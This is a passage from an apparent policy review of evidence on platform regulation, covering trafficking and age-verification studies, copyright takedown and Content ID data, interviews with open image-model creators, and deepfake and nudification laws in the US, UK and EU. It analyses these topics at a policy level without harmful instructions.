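The data cannot rule out a substantial rise or fall in trafficking, and reported cases measure trafficking imperfectly. An earlier paper, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017), studied the opening of Craigslist's "erotic services" section in different cities from 2002. A later version estimated that the section reduced female homicides by 10–17%, possibly because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. Zeng and colleagues' homicide range is wide enough that they could easily have missed a rise of that size if closing the sites had caused one.

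In a survey reported by The Daily Dot, 72.5% of online respondents who relied on sex work for income said their finances had become less stable, and 33.8% reported more violent experiences with clients. The survey recorded harms that police statistics miss, but it had no comparison group, and people hurt by the closures may have been more likely to respond. Goldman (2022) objects in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* that the city study also leaves out male sex workers and lost speech.

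Zeng, Chen and colleagues report contrary evidence in a draft titled *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* They compared prices on a site where customers review escorts and found that, after FOSTA, prices for the youngest group rose by 7–17% relative to prices for older people. They interpret this as a sign that fewer minors were available. They also found that some surviving sites had added warnings or rules against trafficking.

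This would be an important benefit, but the researchers measured it indirectly. The review site did not allow listed ages under 18, so they had to infer which people might be minors. Prices could also have risen because selling sex with young-looking people had become riskier, even if the number of minors had not changed. Goldman's claim that there is no evidence of any benefit is too strong, but the evidence is weak.

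### Age checks and the move to other sites

Since 2023, twenty-five US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. These laws offer a good test of displacement, because states introduced them at different times and large sites responded differently. They do not test whether a law against users affects design, because they put the duty on the site.

Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults, while its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Foreign ownership does not explain the difference, because Pornhub's parent company is Canadian and its rivals' owner is Czech. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that Pornhub acted because it was better known and had already suffered a scandal over child abuse videos.

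Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to study how people reacted to age-verification laws. They built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states intended to approximate what would have happened without the law. After three months, searches for the largest noncompliant site were up 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, were up 23.6%. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports a 51% fall in searches for the main compliant site.

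These percentages do not show how much viewing moved or stopped, because each starts from a different baseline and Google publishes only relative search volumes. The state's figures may also exclude people who connect through a VPN.

Brown and colleagues overcame both problems with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adult internet users. Software on each device recorded visits even when its owner used a VPN. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices elsewhere, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after it. For every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the top 25 adult sites:

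- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites
- 10 stopped.

Only about a fifth of the time people had spent on sites that restricted access disappeared. Traffic figures for Pornhub alone would have exaggerated the laws' effect, because time spent there fell by 54% while total time on adult sites fell by only 8%.

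The panel did not record private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although Pornhub says most of its US visits come from phones. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites. More importantly, the panel contained no minors, the group the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also find a way around the block. But desktop use fell more in homes with children, which suggests the opposite.

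### What the designs have in common

The studies of FOSTA and age checks used different methods but found displacement on a similar scale. About 73 advertisements reappeared for every 100 that Craigslist and Backpage lost, and about 79% of viewing on restricted adult sites continued there or elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that sexual deepfakes also persist despite regulation and disruptions to platforms.

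Displacement is not always nearly complete. Zeng and colleagues cite piracy research that found closing one or two large sites had little effect, while disrupting many at once led some people to switch to legal sources. The effect of a closure therefore depends more on how many convenient substitutes remain than on the size of the site.

All the studies also found that a company can react quickly when it faces legal consequences of its own, but none tested a law that punishes only users. X had a safe harbor to lose, Craigslist faced prosecution, and Pornhub had a direct duty to check ages. They could respond by deleting posts, closing a section and blocking a state, respectively, which requires much less engineering than retraining an AI model to refuse certain requests.

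These studies also do not cover products that keep working without their maker, such as a downloaded image model. The displaced advertisers and viewers still needed a website, which a government could in principle block. The estimates may therefore understate how much misuse would continue after hosted AI services became stricter.

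## Interviews with firms and counts of filter decisions

The field test on X showed that the company acted on copyright reports and ignored others, but it didn't show what its staff were worried about. Some researchers have interviewed people inside technology companies, usually on condition of anonymity. Others have counted the decisions that the companies' systems make. These counts don't depend on what people say about their motives, but they can't show what those motives are.

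### What online services said about copyright notices

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed 29 online service providers and six large senders of copyright notices. They sorted the providers into three groups by how far each had moved beyond the DMCA's procedure.

Most of the providers were "DMCA Classic" services, which received few notices and had people review them. Nine of the 29 received fewer than 100 notices in 2013. "DMCA Auto" services received tens of thousands or even millions of notices a year, largely from automated systems, and processed most of them with their own software. "DMCA Plus" services, like those Sag described, had added filters or tools that let trusted copyright owners remove material themselves.

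A high volume of notices seems to push services from the second group into the third. One provider received fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 and more than a million removal requests a month a few years later. Urban and colleagues thought that services struggling with such volumes tended to adopt DMCA Plus measures, but had too few cases to establish a trend. A filter may therefore become the cheaper option when software can send millions of complaints, even though notice rules give a firm little reason to look for infringement on its own initiative.

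Providers said they usually removed material when in doubt because the penalties were uneven. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each infringed work, whereas someone who sends a false notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. At one company, senior employees met regularly to decide whether to "bet the company" by keeping material they thought a notice had wrongly targeted. Four services said they complied with every request.

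Other services resisted, particularly those with loyal communities of users. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. Unlike the host in the theoretical example, a site that depends on its contributors' goodwill may lose them if it removes material wrongly, and a site that receives few notices can more easily review each one carefully.

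The fear of automated notices also affected the design of complaint forms. An online form saves staff time because the sender has to supply the information the law requires. Some providers still preferred not to offer one because they thought copyright owners' software would use it to flood them with requests. Urban and colleagues could not tell whether forms had this effect.

Only one of the providers and senders reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Providers said users were afraid of being sued, and one described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints to obtain their former wives' addresses. A copyright owner reported sending Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and receiving seven counter-notices. It said two resulted from its own administrative errors and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would not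 sue them there.

These accounts come from people justifying their own decisions. A provider may exaggerate its concern for free speech, and a copyright owner may exaggerate its care in avoiding mistakes. Urban and colleagues acknowledged the risk of "spin" and discounted apparent talking points unless other evidence supported them. Anonymity probably made interviewees more candid, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the interviews. Admissions that reflect badly on a company, such as that it complies with every request, are the most convincing. Urban and colleagues did not interview people whose material the services had removed. Google helped fund the wider project, though the researchers said no funder directed the research or saw the results before publication.

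### How many removal requests were questionable

Urban and colleagues also drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests sent over six months, most of them about Google's web search, and had a team with legal training review it by hand. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the targeted material did not match the work that the sender said it infringed, which implies about 4.5 million such mismatches in the full set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had adequately identified the work or the infringing material.

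The figure measures the quality of the complaints, while over-removal also depends on how the service responds. A court might have upheld many of the questionable requests, and Google may not have removed everything that senders asked it to.

All the requests in that sample appeared to come from automated systems, but people also made many mistakes. In a separate sample about Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the requests, 70% of requests raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of them.

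The number of requests has since grown enormously. Google Search processed more than five billion in 2025, many of them for pages it had never indexed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. No company could have people read that many requests, so the software's accuracy matters much more than it did when Urban and colleagues did their research.

### Music services after Napster

Takedown figures cover only services that exist. To find out whether copyright lawsuits had prevented other services from starting, Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents for *Copyright and innovation*. All had worked in digital music at the time of Napster and afterwards. They came from record companies, technology companies and venture capital firms, according to Kuba (2012) in *Study*.

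Carrier concluded that the Napster ruling and related lawsuits had led to losses of innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and what he called "magic". According to a passage that Kuba quotes from the article, the record labels "had an existing business model that was profitable". This would have given them a reason both to sue new services and to withhold licenses from them.

Steven Marks, the general counsel of the Recording Industry Association of America, rejected this account. According to Techdirt's *RIAA*, he called the harm to innovation a "myth" and presented the music business's move to digital sales as a success. Carrier said in his response to critics, *Copyright and Innovation*, that Marks put too much weight on old business models.

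Both sides had reasons to remember events in their own favor. A founder whose company failed may prefer to blame a lawsuit rather than a poor product, while a record company that sued throughout the period has a reputation to defend. Carrier's interviews are more persuasive because they included people from the record companies, but they can't show how many of the missing services would have succeeded. Lerner and Rafert's finding that investment in cloud computing rose after the Cablevision ruling gives some independent support to the claim about venture capital.

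### What YouTube's figures show

Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, used machine learning to study copyright enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos. This method lets researchers look for patterns across types of video without relying on YouTube's own summaries. But most Content ID claims now only redirect a video's advertising revenue, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a video's disappearance.

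YouTube has published its own figures since 2021. This table shows the 2025 figures for Content ID, as reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Rights holders who used the system | 4,454 |
| Claims where the rights holder chose to earn revenue from the video | Over 90% |
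| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |

Software makes most of these claims automatically. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases, the dispute escalated until the rights holder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

### Why few disputes do not prove accuracy

The figures imply that uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. The rate of mistakes may be far higher, because this counts only successful objections. If 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would add almost 25 million mistakes without changing the dispute rate of 0.51%.

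Uploaders have several reasons to accept a mistaken claim. Someone who earns nothing from a home video loses little if advertising revenue goes to a record company. Others may not know their rights, or may fear that an unsuccessful appeal will lead to a formal removal and a strike against their account. Many people also stop after their first dispute is rejected. According to YouTube, uploaders appealed only 6% of the 1,405,147 failed disputes over claims made in the second half of 2023.

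The official count misses some objections. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies creators who challenged claims in public videos. The count also omits anything people never uploaded because they expected a claim. A filter could therefore appear more accurate over time only because users had learned to avoid it.

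The 67% of disputes that uploaders win is also hard to interpret. People are more likely to dispute claims they are confident are wrong, so the figure can't be applied to all claims. Uploaders usually win because the rights holder releases the claim or doesn't answer in time, and some rights holders may abandon a valid claim because it isn't worth arguing about.

YouTube interprets the figures more favorably. Its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* emphasized how rare disputes were in 2021, particularly for tools that detect copies automatically. In a later report, YouTube said that disputes were rare but gave uploaders "real recourse", and argued that limiting access to Content ID prevents abuse. In the second half of 2023, the rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times higher on its public complaint form than on its other removal tools.

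Uploaders object more often to removals made through the public form, contesting 9.9% of them in 2025. But they have more reason to object to a removal, which takes down the whole video, than to a claim that takes only the revenue. A better comparison is between Content ID claims that rights holders make manually and automated ones. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This supports YouTube's view that automated claims cause fewer objections, though the figures don't measure how many of either kind are wrong.

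Even a correct match can produce a wrongful claim. YouTube describes a news channel that supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system by privately uploading several thousand videos, a method that does not depend on users to report mistakes. They described the technology as advanced and distinguished it from the institutional arrangements around it.

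Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* treated the first set of figures, from 2021, as proof that "overblocking is real". Successful disputes suggest that many claims were unjustified, but most claims do not block anything, and their main harm is often lost income. EFF objected that creators can't effectively protest by leaving because YouTube is "the only game in town". If so, YouTube has less commercial reason to correct mistakes than a smaller site whose users could easily move.

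### What creators of open image models said

AI model marketplaces can also check what people upload, but they can't control what someone does with a model after downloading it. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had built image models by further training existing ones and shared them through sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face or on Discord, a chat service. Seventeen of them did this as a hobby.

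The researchers showed participants a guideline based on Civitai's rules, which restricted models of minors, real people and illegal explicit content. All participants agreed that models producing child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause harm. Twelve wanted marketplaces to ban models capable of serious harm, while seven had reservations about strict rules. One supporter of restrictions said that without safeguards, platforms "could even get sued".

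The creators' main difficulty was making sure their own models were safe. Many popular models combine several others, and a creator may not know what images each was trained on. One participant tested other people's models with chosen prompts before building on them, but the marketplaces offered no official way to confirm that a model was safe. Creators also could not control how their models were used after release, and one found that people had used his to make pornography against his wishes.

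Participants also complained that the rules were vague, and several wanted examples of acceptable training images. One participant, who made memes of soccer players, thought a ban on models of real people was too restrictive for humor. Another said that "ethics are boring" and that demand for sexual and politically offensive images encouraged creators to supply them. Clearer rules would help the meme maker more than they would influence the other participant.

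Kang and colleagues then demonstrated two tools. One was for disclosing a model's sources, and the other was a visible mark that would link each generated image to information about the model. The tools were meant to make models more transparent, but participants mostly valued them as protection and publicity. A creator could use a disclosure to set limits on use and to help deny responsibility for misuse, while a mark could attract new users, as a brand logo does.

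Some participants worried that a visible mark would spoil the image or expose private information about its creator. Three suggested letting users choose whether to show the mark, but someone making a deepfake could then hide it. Some creators also preferred images without watermarks when collecting training data online. Others hoped that attribution tools would let them trace and block people who misused their models. This would work only while people ran the model on a marketplace's servers.

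Private communities often influenced creators more than marketplace rules did. Members could lose access for copying another creator's model, but the groups strictly enforced rules against explicit material only when it harmed a member. Six participants limited some sharing to small groups they trusted. Stricter marketplace rules could therefore move some models into groups that care more about crediting the creator than about the person in the picture. The interviews can't show how often this would happen.

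Participants may also have presented themselves as more responsible than they were. Kang and colleagues noticed signs of this in pilot interviews and tried to reduce it by first mentioning common public concerns about open models. People who build models specifically for nudification had little reason to volunteer, so the study probably overstates support for restrictions among creators as a whole.

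## What deepfake and misuse laws require of AI developers

The act a law forbids determines whether a victim or prosecutor can hold a model's developer responsible for a stranger's deepfake. Some laws forbid only publishing the image, while others forbid making a tool for abuse, running a service that can digitally undress people, or selling an AI system without adequate safeguards. The more directly a law regulates the model, the more likely it is to affect how developers train and release it.

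### Publishing a picture and leaving it online

The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish an intimate image without consent, but not those who only create or possess one, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. A man who uses an AI model to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image and keeps it to himself commits no offense under the Act, though he may under some state laws. In England and Wales, creating the image is also an offense.

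A host must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. An ordinary hash is enough to find those copies, but the victim has to report each newly generated image separately.

This duty applies to websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users. A stand-alone image generator with no public feed has nothing to remove, so the Act requires nothing of its developer. A company that runs a generator inside a social network, as X does with Grok, has the duty only as a host. It could reduce complaints by refusing to generate the images, but the Act does not require it to.

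### Tools made for abuse

England and Wales also punish people who supply the tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, criminalizes making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. That would include an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small add-on file that changes what an image model produces. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who consent to the offense are also liable.

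Mai and colleagues group this offense with laws based on intent, but its wording is wider. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by keeping quiet about its purpose. It has a defense if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. For example, an adult image service could check each subject's identity and consent.

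A separate offense in the same Act covers tools that generate child abuse images. It applies even to people who only possess such a tool, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It had not come into force by August 2026.

Both offenses exempt a host that did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly after finding out. Economic theory predicts that a site for sharing AI models will respond by handling complaints better, since examining models before anyone complains gives it little legal protection.

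In the US, Texas and Tennessee have narrower laws. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images or certain sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" makes the law easy to avoid, because it excludes developers who have any other genuine purpose. Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool designed to create child abuse images, but does not cover images of adults.

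Proving a tool's purpose can be difficult. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under generator laws in either country as of November 2026. Advertisements, file names and saved prompts could serve as evidence, but investigators may seize a model without any of them. Researchers have developed a way to recognize adapters specialized for child abuse images without generating any, by feeding random noise through the model and examining its internal responses. This detects a category of image, but proving an offense involving an adult may require showing that an adapter targets a particular person.

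An offender can also combine parts that are harmless separately, such as a general program for filling in a selected area of a picture and an adapter that reproduces a woman's face. Neither is a nudification tool by itself, so a law about such tools may not apply to the person who supplied either one.

Deepfake and misuse laws probably affect general-purpose developers much as *Grokster* affected file-sharing companies. A developer can avoid sexual advertising and remove suggestive examples without changing the model. A dedicated nudification app doesn't have that option, because making it lawful would remove the feature its customers pay for.

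### Services judged by what they can do

Minnesota's law regulates services by what they do, regardless of the owner's purpose. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing a user to "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. The ban covers only results realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belonged to the person in the picture.

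The law has no exception for a company that tried to prevent the misuse. If a user gets past a good filter, the company has still allowed the service to nudify an image. The maximum penalty applies to each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

The main exemption is for software that requires technical skill from the user, which the law defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". This protects a traditional image editor, in which the user has to paint or assemble the fake by hand. It probably doesn't protect an AI model that is difficult to install but easy to use, because the skill must go into controlling the output.

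xAI argues that the law restricts too much speech and singles out speech by its content, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge refused to block the law on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the judge as saying that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", since the company had waited almost three months to sue.

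The appeals court's October order blocks the law only while xAI pursues its case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), so the order does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Foreseeable abuse without adequate safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries to the AI Act's list of banned practices. One covers realistic sexual or intimate material showing an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

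The first prohibition covers pictures, audio and video. A believable nude body counts as realistic even in an absurd setting, but a cartoon does not. The ban also excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, so it doesn't cover most edits that put someone in a bikini.

A provider, the Act's term for the company that places a system on the market, violates the ban if it intends the system to generate this material. It also violates the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".

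Authorities can consider a system's design, training, capabilities and user-facing features when deciding whether misuse is foreseeable. Nudification has been publicized for years, so the developer of an image editor that can produce realistic nudity would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" appears to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again. The regulation does not set a minimum success rate, so it's unclear whether a prompt that works once in 200 attempts would count.

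The phrase about technical modification separates the provider's responsibility from the user's. Rewording a prompt after a refusal requires no modification, and providers are expected under the regulation to prepare for such foreseeable evasion. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures presumably counts as a significant modification. Adding a ready-made adapter is a harder case, because it changes the model but may take only a few clicks. The regulation doesn't resolve this case, although adapters are among the easiest ways to change what an open-weight model produces.

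Possible safeguards include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of generating it. They don't have to be perfect, whereas Minnesota's law requires them to be. But a safeguard that is adequate now may become inadequate as other companies develop better ones.

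A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or learns about from reports. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. The regulation mentions open-source releases, perhaps because a developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

The ban also covers organizations and professionals who use a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity fall under national criminal law instead.

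Fines for banned practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell systems there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Marking generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The duty began in August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

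This rule requires a change to the product even when nobody misuses it. But a mark does little for the subject of a sexual deepfake, who can be harmed even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. It may help investigators more. Mai and colleagues explain that a watermark on a seized picture could show which model produced it and help distinguish someone who made the picture from someone who downloaded it. Research is mixed on whether fine-tuning removes such watermarks.

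### One image editor under four kinds of law

Suppose a small company makes an image editor that follows written instructions. The company does not advertise the editor for making nude images, but the editor has no safeguard against them. A customer uses it to turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude image, then posts the image on a social network. The company first offers the editor as an app and later publishes the weights for anyone to download.

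| Law | Hosted app | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | The customer commits a crime by posting, and the network must remove the picture after a valid request. The developer has no duty. | The same |
| England and Wales, Texas and Tennessee | The developer is probably not liable, because it made a general editor. | The same, but in England and Wales a person who adapts the weights for nudification may be liable. |
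| Minnesota, if the law comes back into force | The developer is liable for each nudifying use. | The developer may be liable for downloads, but might argue that it no longer controls the copies. |
| EU AI Act | The developer must add adequate safeguards or stop offering the app. | The developer probably has to build in safeguards before release. |

The answer in England could change if the company kept selling the editor to its customers after learning that most of them used it for nudity. A reasonable person might then conclude that the company was supplying the editor for that use. Without any safeguard, the company would also struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. A company that only publishes weights can't see how people use them, so it is less likely to learn this.

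The possible penalties also differ greatly. If customers used the app to nudify 200 pictures, the maximum penalty in Minnesota would be $100 million. If the company had annual turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine under the EU ban would be €700,000, because it is a small company. A court or regulator might impose much less in either case, but a cautious developer would have more reason to leave Minnesota than the EU.

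A filter on prompts and finished pictures might satisfy the EU test for the app. A separate filter offers much less protection for the weights, because users can leave it out. The developer would have to consider removing explicit pictures from the training data or training the model to refuse. According to the regulation, the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, so it doesn't require them to abandon image editing.

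A company that publishes only a model's weights could also argue that the provider is whoever built the app. The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as an interface, to become a system. But the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to banned practices, and the reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers meant to cover at least some of them.

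If that argument succeeded, the EU would regulate the company that adapts a model but not the one that trained it. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's economic model, this arrangement can reduce safety if the original developer shares in the app's revenue.

### Voices, likenesses and elections

Legislators writing voice and likeness laws must also choose whether to judge a tool by its purpose or its function. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices, including simulations of them, from unauthorized commercial use. It also makes a company liable for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission.

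A model trained to imitate one famous singer clearly fits that description. A general voice-cloning service is harder to classify. Its function is to copy voices, but its customers decide whose voice to copy and whether to get permission. Its developer could reduce the risk by requiring the speaker to record a statement of consent, which would also help show that unauthorized copying was not the service's main purpose.

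The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorized replicas. It would also require some hosts to use fingerprint matching to keep copies of a removed replica from being reposted, which goes beyond the Take It Down Act's duty to look for identical copies.

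Election deepfake laws have fared worse in court. In 2024 California banned people from distributing certain deceptive election deepfakes, and separately required large platforms to remove or label them. A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025, finding that the ban on distribution violated the First Amendment and that the duty on platforms conflicted with Section 230. But Minnesota's election deepfake law had survived a challenge by Musk's company as of July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

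AI developers have less legal reason to block political deepfakes than sexual ones, at least in the United States, because the First Amendment gives political speech especially strong protection and a fake video of a candidate may be satire. Courts can also usually establish whether a picture shows nudity and whether its subject consented, but whether a political video would deceive voters is much more open to dispute.

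### Whether Section 230 protects generated images

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, and it defines the provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. An AI company could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instructions, and that its software only followed those instructions. An opponent could argue that the user supplied a photograph of a clothed person and the model added the part that made the picture unlawful.

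The opposing argument seems stronger for nudification. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case about a roommate-matching website, that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. In 2021 the same court allowed parents to sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving, reasoning that the claim concerned Snap's own product design. Neither case involved generative AI, but both suggest that a victim could sue over a model's design or output without treating its developer as the publisher of someone else's content.

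A website that distributes other people's models has a stronger claim to Section 230 immunity than their developers do, because it did not create the models. A small developer could therefore be more exposed to state law than the much larger site that distributes its model.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that only the federal government can regulate platforms because of Section 230. His argument is most convincing for state laws that make hosts remove users' posts, such as California's. Minnesota's nudification law, by contrast, covers software that makes the image, and it expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged.

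Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, which could matter for the ELVIS Act. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state likeness laws. The NO FAKES bill avoids this dispute by classifying its new right as intellectual property.

### Why possession laws make safety testing difficult

If a developer tests its model's safeguards by asking for child abuse images and the model complies, the developer has created illegal material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, British Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such images or faced significant legal risk if they did. As a result, they could not tell when safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

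Tests involving adults are easier to conduct lawfully because adults can consent. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face on a nude body, and 70% did. To assess whether a model can produce child abuse images, researchers have to use substitute tests. They might test separately whether the model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity, but a model that can do both might combine them in ways those tests do not reveal.

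Possession laws could conceivably apply to a model itself. US Justice Department guidance treats data that someone can convert into an abuse image as equivalent to the image. If a court applied that principle to model weights, it could find that a developer possesses illegal material because of what was in the model's training data. But a model does not normally store its training pictures as separate files. In one study cited by Mai and colleagues, researchers tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and recovered near copies of only 109, or about 0.03%. Small adapters might retain more, because people often train them on only a few pictures.

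The Crime and Policing Act allows the British government to create a defense for people it authorizes to test AI systems. The government can attach conditions to an authorization and charge fees. This power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it provides no defense until ministers issue regulations. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defense was not yet operating.

The Act's list of offenses that the defense can cover includes creating adult intimate images and making child abuse image generators. It omits the new offense of making or supplying an adult nudification tool, though ministers can add it. Someone who only asks an existing model for a prohibited image may not need protection from that offense, but someone who retrains a model to find out how easily it becomes a nudification tool might. Without the defense, they would have to argue that a reasonable person would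 not consider the model made for that use.

The United States has no comparable testing exemption. The EU's ban on systems that produce child abuse images allows legitimate safety testing only where national law provides a defense, yet the EU also expects safeguards to work "demonstrably". A developer without legal permission to test the finished model may find it easier to show what it removed from the training data than what the model can still produce.

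### Regulating use or regulating tools

The main argument for regulating only use is that the same software can make both lawful and unlawful pictures. A medical illustrator may need realistic nudity, and an adult performer may want to edit their own photographs. Lack of consent makes a picture abusive, and the user may know about it, but the software cannot detect it. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning to protect the Betamax.

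US free speech law strengthens this argument. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that purely synthetic sexual imagery is protected unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. A developer that blocks every nude image to avoid liability would therefore block some protected expression. A law against using the software to depict someone without consent can be narrower.

A law on use usually applies after somebody has made the picture, and if the offender keeps it private, the victim may never find out. Offenders are also targeting more people they know. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which 55.8% of nudification targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They also cite an estimate of more than 40 million unique visitors a month to nudification sites, far more than the police could investigate individually.

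Kraakman's standards favor holding the operator of a hosted model responsible here. The harm is serious, penalties for users are hard to enforce, and the operator can refuse to make the picture. A general-purpose photo editor could refuse to generate realistic nudity from uploaded photographs, leaving lawful work of this kind to specialist services that verify consent. This would inconvenience some legitimate users but wouldn't affect most people who use a photo editor.

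Some laws aimed at tools are harder to justify than others. Minnesota's law would penalize a company with good safeguards if one of them failed, which encourages companies to block too much and makes the market risky for small developers. The EU's standard of reasonable and adequate safeguards is easier to defend, although its vague terms leave developers unsure how much they must do. A rule against tools made for abuse is the easiest to justify because it affects few legitimate products.

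The case for regulating tools is weaker when users can download a model's weights. A developer can remove training data or add refusals before release, but each measure may make the model less useful for lawful work. The benefit depends on how much time and skill a user needs to undo the measure. If a free adapter restores the missing ability in a few minutes, the measure mostly burdens people who use the original model lawfully.

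## What companies running AI image, video and music services changed

Deepfake and misuse laws should affect hosted AI services first, because their operators can add safeguards at any time. But one of the first popular image generators already had strong safeguards when hardly any of these laws existed.

### DALL-E 2's safeguards

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group of people access to DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Virginia, California and a few other US states already had laws on sexual deepfakes, but those laws applied to people who made or shared the images. Congress passed the Take It Down Act three years later.

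OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data before training the model, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, then had people label the pictures the classifiers were likely to get wrong. The company preferred false alarms to misses because it could train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters discarded about 5% of the data, mostly pictures that broke no rule. The full set held hundreds of millions of pictures, so OpenAI must have discarded at least ten million.

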